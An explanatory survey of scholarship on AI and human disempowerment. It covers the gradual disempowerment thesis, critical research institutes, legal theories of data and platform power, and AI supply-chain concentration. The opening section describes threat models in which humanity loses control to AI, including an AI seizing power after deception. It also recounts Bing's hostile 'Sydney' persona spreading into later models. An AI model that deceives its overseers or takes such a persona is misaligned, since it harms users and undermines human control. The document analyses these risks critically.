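# What AI ethics and political-economy scholars say about human disempowerment

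## Who these scholars are and what gradual disempowerment means

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's influence over the institutions that shape their lives, such as the firms that employ them and sell to them, the governments that tax and police them, and the media that inform them about the world. Two groups of researchers study the part that artificial intelligence (AI) plays in this loss. The AI safety community, made up of researchers and organisations mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, asks whether humanity as a whole could lose control of its future. Lawyers, economists, sociologists and computer scientists outside that community have long studied how particular people are already losing power through online platforms, software that supervises work, automated government decisions and the growth of a few very large companies.

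AI safety researchers and scholars of AI ethics and political economy both ask how ordinary people lose influence over the institutions that govern them. The safety researchers tend to reason from what AI may become able to do, while the other scholars mostly reason from cases, such as a warehouse, a benefits office or a merger. The most developed answer within the safety community is gradual disempowerment, the argument that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover.

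### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in January 2025. Jan Kulveit belongs to a research group at Charles University in Prague, and the five co-authors include the machine learning researchers David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Earlier writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, had concentrated on two dangers. People might misuse AI deliberately, for example to make a biological weapon, or an AI system with aims of its own might seize power abruptly after a period of deception. Kulveit and colleagues assume neither. In their scenario AI improves by increments, no AI system plots anything, and people and institutions simply follow their local incentives. They build the case from six claims:

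1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, currently produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences, but nothing inherent in them guarantees this.
2. Two things keep these systems in line with human preferences: deliberate human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
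4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one can make trouble in another worse. Economic power can buy favourable regulation, for instance, and favourable regulation can bring more economic power.
6. If several systems drift at once, humans would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they might be unable to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

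Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" more broadly than most AI researchers, who usually mean that an AI system does what its designers intend. They also call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They do not claim that present institutions are just or satisfy everybody.

The argument depends most on the second claim. Explicit alignment is deliberate steering through means such as votes, strikes, boycotts, donations and purchases guided by people's values. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions that depend on human work and thought to serve people because of that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit alignment more important in the economy, and suggest that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

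They use a cup of coffee as an example. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas maintain a long production chain, mostly out of self-interest. These workers don't need to care about the customer to serve them, because the customer has money, and customers have money mainly because they can do work that somebody will pay for. If AI systems did that work instead, wages would by default stop being the main way people get money, and others would have less reason to grow, ship and brew coffee for them.

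Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, has stayed near 60% for over a century. People are therefore both the main buyers and the main suppliers in the economy. If the labour share fell, household buying power would fall too, unless income were redistributed on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the coffee story is simplified, because monopolies, government intervention and costs that fall on outsiders distort real markets, including the market for coffee.

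Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. A calculator, for example, still needed someone to decide what to calculate. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including deciding what to calculate, and so leave them little to move on to. In a simplified model they present, wages rise during the first stage of automation and collapse before machines can perform every task. If wages followed this pattern, early growth would not count against the argument, which makes the argument hard to test with early wage data.

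Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the shift from people to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Companies that employ people must also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules that have few equivalents for software. Workers who expect a machine to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which makes the replacement happen sooner. Kulveit and colleagues call this last effect anticipatory disinvestment.

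They apply the same reasoning to the state, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue or similar outside income, are a partial example of what happens when this need weakens. Their governments can act more independently of their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might become similarly independent. Automated police and military forces would remove a further check, since even a dictator needs human agents, who can refuse orders.

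The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread, and point out that all of them have so far needed human hosts. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create, select and pass on cultural material could make ideas less dependent on people. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small.

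Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens who live on government payments would lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the government would gain influence over them. Using the state to protect culture would carry a similar danger, since officials would gain more say over what people read and hear.

Disempowerment comes in two degrees. Under relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and may even grow richer through investments, redistribution or a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. GDP rises and public services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them on legislation, draft it and interpret existing law. The authors compare the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists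 now produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, even though their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop making goods that only humans need because human customers had become a small part of the market. Some goods, such as virtual entertainment, could still be plentiful. The authors regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

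They also stress that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. The argument appeared again at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Critics have since disputed, among other things, whether power would pass to AI systems or to the people who own them.

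### The scholars outside the AI safety community

Kulveit and colleagues draw on political economy, the study of how economic arrangements and political power shape each other, when they use Tilly and the rentier state. Many of the scholars outside the safety community work in this tradition. Monopoly and lobbying, which complicate the coffee story, are among their main subjects.

Others do sociotechnical research, which studies a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. A purely technical study of software that decides who receives a welfare benefit might measure how often the software makes mistakes. A sociotechnical study would also cover the caseworkers who may or may not override it, the contract with its supplier, and the appeals procedure.

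**AI Now Institute.** According to an encyclopedia entry on Amba Kak, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford started AI Now in 2017 after a White House symposium. Kak now runs it with Sarah Myers West, while Whittaker remains chief adviser and Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022. Foundations fund its work, and it accepts no money from corporate donors. Its central concerns are commercial surveillance, a lack of public accountability and the consolidation of power in very few companies.

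In 2026 the AI Now Institute published a toolkit for state and local governments that want to stop the expansion of AI data centres, a second report on apps that hire out nurses by the shift, and a study of the security risks of AI agents that companies use for cyber defence. It also lists testimony by its staff to a Senate committee and a House subcommittee in June 2026, followed by testimony to New York City Council members in October.

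The technology researcher danah boyd conceived **Data & Society** in 2013 as an independent body to observe the social and political effects of data-centred technology. By 2022 it had about forty staff, and Charlton McIlwain of New York University was succeeding boyd as president of the board (Data & Society, 2022). Janet Haven is executive director. Data & Society says in its *Annual Report* on 2025 that it aims to move power away from the technology industry and towards communities, movements and public-minded institutions. Its researchers did fieldwork that year in Atlanta, western Pennsylvania, Virginia and California, much of it on data centres. They also published a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessments, in which an agency examines how a system is likely to affect the people subject to it.

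The newest programme is AI Civics, which Data & Society (2026) launched in May with $2 million from Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies. The two-year programme will teach people how to influence local decisions about AI, starting in libraries, with the Digital Public Library of America as its first partner. Meg Young, who leads it, said that many people "feel disempowered and forced into a reactive position to AI adoption," referring to students, families and workers whom schools and employers had not consulted. Kulveit and colleagues use the same word for a condition that would affect all of humanity and might be permanent.

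The **Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR)** grew out of a dispute at Google. In 2020 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, with colleagues including the linguist Emily M. Bender. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a draft from Bender in the days after Gebru left, when much about the sequence of events was still unclear.

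Google and Gebru disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. According to VentureBeat's *Google AI ethics co-lead Timnit Gebru says she was fired*, Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, told research staff that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference before the company finished reviewing it. Dean also wrote that the paper fell short of Google's standard for publication, that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru acknowledged setting conditions and offering to agree on a last date if Google refused them. But in The Next Web's *Backlash intensifies* (2020), she denied resigning and said Google had fired her over an email to colleagues. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other supporters signed a letter of protest. Later accounts differ about the motive. DAIR attributes the dismissal to Gebru's complaints about workplace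 discrimination, whereas Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) attributes it to the paper.

Gebru launched the institute on 2 December 2021 with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. In its announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised research free from the influence of large technology companies. Gebru is still executive director and received a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, as Democracy Now! reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). The sociologist Alex Hanna directs research.

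The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, which describes an $800,000 grant from 2025, divides DAIR's work into three areas: data that marginalised groups can use to press for change, research methods that do not exploit the people involved, and designs for alternative technology. Several of DAIR's researchers come from the occupations they study. One drove deliveries for Amazon, and another does piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform and organises its workers. DAIR also runs the Data Workers' Inquiry jointly with the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany. In this project, data workers (people paid to label, check or moderate the material used to train and run AI systems) investigate their own working conditions and publish the results as reports, films and zines.

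**Law and Political Economy Project.** Legal scholars around Yale Law School, including Amy Kapczynski and David Singh Grewal, started this project in 2017, at first as a blog. Law and political economy is a school of legal scholarship which holds that legal rules create markets and market power. Kapczynski and Grewal set out its programme in 2020 with Jedediah Britton-Purdy and K. Sabeel Rahman, in *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework*. They argued that American legal scholars had come to judge property, contract and competition law by its efficiency, while constitutional scholars ignored economic power. The project promotes work that brings questions of power, equality and democracy back into both areas of law.

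Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who study how new technology affects jobs, wages and inequality. In 2024 they launched the university's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which supports research and policy proposals on technology that makes workers more productive without making them dispensable. Acemoglu and Johnson shared that year's Nobel memorial prize in economics with James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the gains from technology reach most people only when workers and citizens have enough power to claim them.

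**Open Markets Institute.** Barry Lynn, a journalist who writes about monopoly, ran the Open Markets programme at New America, a Washington think tank that received funding from Google. In 2017 Lynn publicly welcomed a European antitrust fine against Google, and New America cut its ties with the programme soon afterwards. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google had influenced the decision. Lynn's team became an independent institute the same year. It campaigns for stricter enforcement of competition law and extended that campaign to AI in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023).

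Two of these six groups took their present form after a break with Google or with an institution that Google funded. This history helps explain why so many of these researchers treat who funds research as part of their subject. Asked what needed to change in American science, Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that its incentives must be separated from corporations and the military. Refusing corporate money, however, leaves small institutes dependent on a fairly short list of foundations.

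The groups also differ in what they examine and where they would intervene. The AI Now entry in the last column draws on the positions in the institute's *Featured Research Areas*.

| Who they are | What they study | By what methods | Where they want to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute: policy researchers | Corporate power in AI, data centres, labour, health care, security | Policy analysis, industry research, legislative testimony | Structural reform of large technology companies; firm legal limits on uses of AI at work |
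| Data & Society: social scientists and policy staff | Effects of AI on work, democracy, communities and climate | Fieldwork, trials of impact assessments, policy briefs | Legislation, public purchasing of technology, civic education |
| DAIR: computer scientists, sociologists, organisers | Harms of present AI systems, data work, neglected languages | Ethnography, worker-led inquiry, data analysis, building small tools | Who sets the research agenda; conditions of data work |
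| Law and Political Economy Project: legal scholars | How legal rules create markets and private power | Legal and historical analysis | Law of property, contract, labour and competition |
| MIT economists: Acemoglu, Autor, Johnson | Automation, wages and inequality | Economic models, statistics, economic history | Direction of innovation, through taxes, research funding and worker voice |
| Open Markets Institute: journalists, lawyers, policy analysts | Monopoly, including in AI | Legal research, reporting, advocacy | Competition law and regulation of dominant firms |

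These scholars do not form one school, and some would object to being grouped together. Lynn and the MIT economists, Acemoglu and Johnson, want to reform markets. Lynn wants to break up or restrain concentrated private power, and he values competition for the sake of liberty as well as low prices. Acemoglu and Johnson worry more about what companies choose to invent, since a competitive industry could still invest heavily in replacing workers. Law and political economy scholars range from reformers to socialists, but they are all skeptical of talk of leaving markets alone, because they think legislatures and courts built those markets.

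Other writers reject capitalism itself. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff give a Marxist analysis of AI and look for an alternative to production for profit. Breaking a large AI company into several competing ones would not address their objection, because the new companies would still operate for profit.

Much of the work at DAIR and Data & Society takes no position on capitalism as a whole. A study there may try only to explain one case, such as a labelling contractor, a city's purchasing rules or the neighbours of a data centre. Not all of these researchers oppose AI. DAIR holds that AI can benefit communities when they have a say in its design, that it is "not always the solution," and that people should block it where it does more harm than good.

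## How law turns data and platforms into private power

Law and political economy scholars cite personal data as an example of how legal rules can create private power. In the United States nobody formally owns facts about people, yet companies that collect them are among the most valuable in the world. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, calls this arrangement informational capitalism, an economy in which profit depends mainly on controlling data, software and networks. The term comes from the sociologist Manuel Castells.

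Cohen's *Between Truth and Power* (2019) describes the legal changes behind this economy. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), Amy Kapczynski builds on the book and adds an account of how companies keep legislators from undoing those changes. In outline, companies record what people do and use contracts and trade secrecy to gain exclusive control of the records. They then run the marketplaces where others must trade, and they rely on legal immunities and free-speech law to resist regulation. Most of this law is American.

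### Recording behaviour

Companies tried to study their customers long before the internet. *Law for the Platform Economy* (Cohen, 2017) begins with the Sears, Roebuck mail-order catalogue, whose owners knew little about individual buyers and sold what they imagined people wanted. Arthur Nielsen later offered advertisers more exact data from a device that recorded when a household's radio was on and which station was playing. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the early browser company Netscape developed the cookie, a small piece of code that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Cookies let an online shop track what was in a customer's basket, and longer-lasting ones let it recognise visitors when they returned on a later day. Anyone with a server could now collect data on users, and so could outside firms that handled a site's advertising or payments.

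Google at first used records of people's searches to improve its results. From 2002 it also used these records to predict which advertisements a person would click, and it auctioned advertising space based on those predictions.

Technology let companies record personal information, but they also needed the legal freedom to keep it. Cohen (2018) likens the processing of this information to bioprospecting, the search for commercially useful substances in living things. Such extraction depends on a legal idea that makes the resource available to take. Cohen finds that idea in the public domain, intellectual property law's term for material that nobody has a prior claim to.

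Kapczynski illustrates the point with *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors at a university hospital treated John Moore for leukaemia and, without telling him, used cells from his surgery to develop a cell line, which the university patented. California's Supreme Court held that Moore had no property right in the cells, partly because such a right would threaten the economic incentive to do medical research. Kapczynski reads the case as an early decision about data, because the judges favoured whoever collected and processed the material over the person it came from.

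Regulators made similar choices. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, generally allowed companies to harvest data if they gave notice and obtained consent, however long the notice was. American health privacy law lets holders of medical records trade them freely once they remove identifying details. Legislators could have chosen a different rule from one that lets whoever gathers data first keep it.

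### Contracts and secrecy in place of ownership

American copyright law does not cover facts, and nobody can patent an algorithm as such, so companies rely on contracts and trade secrecy instead. These seem weaker because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and a trade secret does not protect against a rival who works out the same thing by honest means.

A platform's position in its network makes up for much of this weakness. Everyone who uses Uber has to go through its software, so the company can make them all accept the same terms. Neither drivers nor passengers see enough to work out how the algorithms operate. Some companies' terms also forbid research that might reveal how their platforms work. When Kapczynski wrote, certain breaches of such terms risked being treated as crimes under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though the Supreme Court narrowed that statute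 in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

Courts and legislatures had to strengthen contract and trade secret law before platforms could use them this way. Judges accepted "click-wrap" agreements, in which a user consents by clicking a button. An influential 1939 definition had limited trade secrets to processes or devices in continuous use in a business. A 1979 model law dropped that limit and protected single pieces of information, including the knowledge that a certain process does not work. Congress added a federal trade secrets statute in 2016.

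Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, makes a more general version of the argument in *The Code of Capital* (2019). A field, a debt or an invention is only an asset, according to Pistor, until lawyers give it legal protections that a state will enforce. Then it becomes capital, which can produce wealth for its holder over time. The protections have four effects:

- **Priority** ranks the holder's claim above competing claims.
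- **Durability** makes the claim last, for instance by shielding it from some creditors.
- **Universality** makes the claim hold against everybody, including people who never agreed to it.
- **Convertibility** lets the holder exchange the asset for state money when its price might otherwise collapse.

Lawyers obtain these effects by combining the law of property, contract, collateral, trusts, companies and bankruptcy. Data fits this scheme imperfectly, because a company that relies on secrecy loses control of its data once the secret is out and cannot stop a competitor from collecting similar data independently. But few competitors can do that if one company runs the only place where the data arises. Cohen and Kapczynski therefore pay more attention to the practical effect of a company's rights than to whether a court would call them property.

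### From markets to platforms

Cohen argues that platforms replace markets instead of entering them, because a platform is a company with its own aims and its software arranges how buyers and sellers meet. In a textbook market, no single participant sets those terms. Manufacturers in 1900 could survive outside the Sears catalogue because much trade was still local. Many stayed out because Sears demanded large quantities or because they feared a boycott by local shopkeepers. Today access to Amazon, a search engine or a card payment network is increasingly necessary to reach any customers, and the company that controls access sets the legal and technical conditions.

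Amazon can also watch what sells on its marketplace and bring out competing products. If it can tell who would pay more for an audiobook, it can charge that person more. Kapczynski suspects that companies want data largely to set prices this way, and less to change people's behaviour.

Economists usually explain the size of platforms by network effects, which make a network more useful to each member as more people join. In *The Platform-Property Paradox* (2026), Nikolas Guggenberger, who teaches law at the University of Houston, accepts that large networks create this value but denies that one company must capture it. Customers of different telephone companies can call each other, so they share the benefit of a large network. Social media companies can keep the benefit to themselves because the law lets them exclude outsiders. Guggenberger identifies five bodies of law that have this effect: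 contract; intellectual property and trade secrecy; privacy and data protection; trespass and hacking law; and the law protecting platforms from liability for what their users do. He compares the result to the enclosure of common meadows in England.

Property normally lets owners profit from the benefits they create for others, divides the world into manageable parts, and protects people's independence. The paradox in the title, Guggenberger argues, is that on platforms the first function works so well that it defeats the other two, because the profits lead to concentration. When Amazon's cloud service failed on 20 October 2025, millions of people lost access to applications run by other organisations. The failure is good evidence of dependence on one supplier, but it does not show whether property law or the economics of large data centres caused that dependence. The telephone comparison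 bears more directly on the legal claim, although connecting telephone calls is simpler than connecting social networks with different rules and features.

### Keeping regulators out

Since 1996, the federal provision Section 230 has protected online services from most liability for what their users post. Kapczynski argues that companies have also found ways to shield their power from elected majorities. She calls this encasement, a term she takes from the historian Quinn Slobodian.

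Companies can resist disclosing information by invoking the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. In 2002 a federal appeals court relied on that decision to strike down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report cigarette ingredients to the state, which could publish them if doing so might benefit public health. Companies have since made similar arguments against disclosing the chemicals used in fracking, the workings of voting machines and the prices of medicines. Kapczynski expected technology companies to do the same for their data and algorithms.

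Free-speech law gives companies another defence. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma ruled against a website that had sued Google for maliciously lowering its search ranking, holding that the rankings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Apple made a related argument in 2016, when the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted it to write code to unlock a suspect's iPhone. Kapczynski thinks this reasoning leads to absurd results. By that reasoning, Volkswagen could claim a free-speech right not to repair the software in diesel cars it had designed to secretly exceed emissions limits.

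The courts have not gone that far. The FBI withdrew its request before a judge ruled on Apple's argument, so that case shows only what companies ask for. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging users' posts as expression that the Constitution can protect. It did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

Trade agreements restrict legislators in a third way. The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement bars Canada, Mexico and the United States from requiring companies to keep data on local servers as a condition of doing business. Canada had used such requirements to make it easier to apply its own law to sensitive information, including health data.

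Advocates and scholars outside industry also helped build these defences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, brought the first case in which a court accepted that software is speech. It was defending an academic against government limits on exporting encryption software. Kapczynski includes herself among the scholars who campaigned for an open internet and, without meaning to, supplied arguments that large platforms later found useful.

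### Why one person's consent cannot protect another

Most privacy law tries to protect people by giving individuals a say over their own data. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argues that this approach overlooks the main reason companies want data, which is to learn about whole groups of people. Companies can apply what they learn from some members of a group to all the others.

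In 2018, privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to images of prisoners' and arrestees' tattoos so that they could develop software to recognise them. Viljoen bases her main example on this project. She imagines a company that sells the police a finished product, which matches tattoos and assesses whether they indicate gang membership. The police detain Ben because his tattoo matches a photograph of Adam's in the database.

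Suppose officials photographed Adam in prison. A legal right to refuse would help both men, since Adam would probably use it and the police could not then use his picture against Ben. Suppose instead that Adam has left a gang and regrets having joined. He posts a photograph of his tattoo on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. The software company buys the website and trains its product on the pictures. Adam has consented and the police are using his photograph as he intended, but they may still detain Ben, who never agreed to any of this.

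Stronger consent rules would not help Ben, because he has no data on the website to withdraw. Even if Adam changed his mind, the company could use photographs from other people with the same tattoo, since it needs many pictures rather than any particular one. Viljoen calls the dealings between Adam and the company a vertical relation, which contracts and privacy law already cover. The link between Adam and Ben is a horizontal relation, which the law mostly ignores. The people who supply data may be entirely different from the people on whom a company uses it.

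Viljoen thinks it is misleading to call the effect on Ben an externality, as economists might. An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction, such as pollution from a factory. The company in her example makes its money from conclusions about people like Ben, whereas a factory owner would gladly be rid of the smoke.

Her real cases are less clear-cut. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the Facebook profiles of about 87 million users through an app that about 270,000 people had downloaded. Most of the 87 million were friends of those people. American immigration agencies bought location data, drawn from games and weather apps on millions of phones, to find people they suspected of being in the country illegally. In both cases the data could have included that of the people at risk, so stronger individual rights might have protected some of them.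 The location data still supports another part of her argument, because millions of phone owners gave up the same kind of information but only a small and already vulnerable group faced arrest as a result.

Viljoen concludes that people should decide collectively which uses of data to allow. Individual consent can also prevent good uses, because the people who would benefit from someone else's data have no say in whether that person shares it.

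### Surveillance capitalism and its critics

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gives a different explanation in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the best-known book on this subject. She argues that companies such as Google and Facebook treat human experience as free raw material for predictions of what people will do. They sell the predictions, then try to make them come true by influencing behaviour. Zuboff calls this ability to shape what people do instrumentarian power. One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which led players to visit shops that had paid to be destinations. Another is an experiment in which Facebook raised voter turnout by changing messages in millions of users' feeds.

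Kapczynski praises Zuboff's description of the business model but doubts that it controls people as effectively as Zuboff fears. In the most prominent study of psychologically targeted advertising, roughly 7,700 people had to see an advertisement to produce one additional purchase, and other researchers argued that the study overestimated even this small effect. These experiments tested advertisements, so they provide little evidence about AI systems that hold long personal conversations.

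A second objection is to Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism depends on lawlessness. Kapczynski replies that the companies depend on contract law, trade secrecy and immunity from liability at every step. Zuboff's claim suggests that legislators need only extend the law to activities it does not yet cover, but on Kapczynski's account they would have to change rules that already favour the companies.

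Kapczynski also finds Zuboff too concerned with individual autonomy and too uncritical of other kinds of capitalism. Zuboff admires Apple for serving its customers and mentions its tax avoidance and the conditions in its suppliers' factories only in passing. She gives little space to monopoly, to Amazon's power over its workers, or to the disabled people who lose support because of automated decisions. These forms of power do not depend on changing anyone's mind. Amazon can raise a seller's fees even if its advertisements persuade nobody, so weak evidence for manipulation is a smaller problem for Cohen's theory than for Zuboff's.

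### Whether this is still capitalism

Some writers on the left think that platforms have ended capitalism. In *The Left must embrace freedom*, Yanis Varoufakis (2026), an economist and former finance minister of Greece, argues that a "technofeudal" class now rules through cloud capital, meaning machines that produce no goods for sale but can modify people's behaviour. In his view, the owners of these machines collect rent, or income from controlling access, whereas capitalists used to earn profits in competitive markets. The French economist Cédric Durand made a related case in *Technoféodalisme* (2020). He argues that users depend on platforms much as peasants depended on a lord's land, and that the dominant companies gain more by capturing value than by producing it.

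Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, replied to both in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He points out that large technology companies invest heavily and compete with one another, which feudal lords had little reason to do. He adds that capitalists have always used state support, force and unpaid resources alongside wage labour, so finding these in Silicon Valley does not prove that a new system has begun. His argument about investment has grown stronger since then. Allison Stanger's *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $700 billion on new infrastructure this year.

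The disagreement is partly about definitions. Kapczynski follows the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, who holds that capitalists profit from people's dependence on markets, while feudal lords used military, political and judicial force. By this test, an Amazon seller who pays high fees to reach customers is still living under capitalism, although a company that writes a marketplace's rules and judges its disputes does hold some of a lord's powers.

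The choice of word matters mainly for deciding what to do. Varoufakis believes that regulation and antitrust law can no longer restrain the technology companies. He wants each employee to hold one share and one vote, which would also require new company law and property rules. He and the law and political economy scholars agree that property rights cause the problem, but disagree about whether solving it requires replacing them.

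### Extending the analysis to AI models and agents

Guggenberger counts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, among the points through which commerce and communication must now pass, along with app stores and social media. Network effects explain the power of chatbots less well than that of the other two, since a chatbot does not become more useful to one person just because a friend uses it.

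Stanger suggests another reason users might stay. Over months of conversation, an AI system builds up a history of a person's corrections and preferences, which the person cannot take to a competitor. The company that trained the model also owns the infrastructure and can change the terms of use on its own. Stanger compares these arrangements to a constitution that the public had no part in writing. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered its most capable model only to about fifty chosen partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that one private company made it alone.

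Her argument also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Chips announced in 2026 allow a laptop to run a fairly powerful model without a cloud service. But the laptop's owner gains little control if the seller still sets the agent's permissions and can change them. An agent may also read thousands of web pages and pass on only an answer, so the user depends on it to choose what matters.

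Stanger goes too far in claiming that people have no exit. Many can use several companies' systems, and some can run their own model. She also doesn't measure how often losing a conversation history keeps someone from switching. Her stronger point is that companies are applying two familiar methods, terms of use and exclusive control of data, to a product that people consult about almost everything.

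Viljoen's argument carries over even more directly, because she wrote it with machine learning in mind. A company can train a model on data from one group of people and use it to judge another group that has never dealt with the company. Free-speech law has also come up in a suit against Character.AI, brought by a mother whose son killed himself after long exchanges with one of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech.

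### Legal rules and cultural competition

In the cultural part of their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues also expect systems beyond people's control to steer what people notice and believe. They attribute this to competition among ideas, and say AI could free ideas from the need for human hosts.

The legal scholars look instead for the rules that make such steering possible. In *Introduction* (2018), an essay on platforms and law, Cohen describes legal institutions as human creations "whose form and function are not preordained." Guggenberger similarly denies that technology made the concentration of digital markets inevitable.

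These explanations are compatible up to a point, because law sets the rules under which ideas compete. A feed that keeps people scrolling is profitable partly because the law lets its owner collect data on them and use it to sell advertising. Different rules would reward different material, but legal reform would change only part of this process. If people could move their conversation histories freely between AI companions, companies would have to compete harder for them, and the company with the most absorbing companion might still win. Later models learned the "Sydney" persona from published conversations that nobody had enclosed, and the larger digital commons that Guggenberger recommends would not have prevented that.

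Kapczynski's work also gives reason to doubt that the rules could easily be changed. An ordinary legislative majority cannot override a constitutional ruling on trade secrets or speech, or rewrite a trade agreement by itself. Reform would require voters who can still pressure governments and courts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this influence to weaken as states come to need their citizens less.

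## How control of chips, cloud computing and models becomes concentrated

A company's terms of use give it power only over people who cannot easily go elsewhere. For AI, how easily people can do so depends on how many firms can supply each thing an AI product needs.

A chatbot comes at the end of a long chain of production. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits on silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make chips designed by other companies, such as Nvidia, and joins the chips to fast memory from three suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, a business called cloud computing. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent this power to train and run their models. Software companies build the models into office programs, search engines and phone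 assistants. Every step also depends on electricity and refined minerals.

Critics of the industry argue that a few firms dominate individual stages of the AI supply chain and use their position in one stage to gain control of the next.

### Measuring each layer

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If three firms have shares of 60, 30 and 10, the index is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 2.2 here. Since 2023, US agencies have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

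Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole chain, using figures available in July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
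| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Some data sources group small suppliers together. Akimitsu counts such a group in the market total but does not square its share, so the scores are minimums. For AI accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the computing, Akimitsu has only the leading firm's share, which is 86%, so the index would be at least 7,396.

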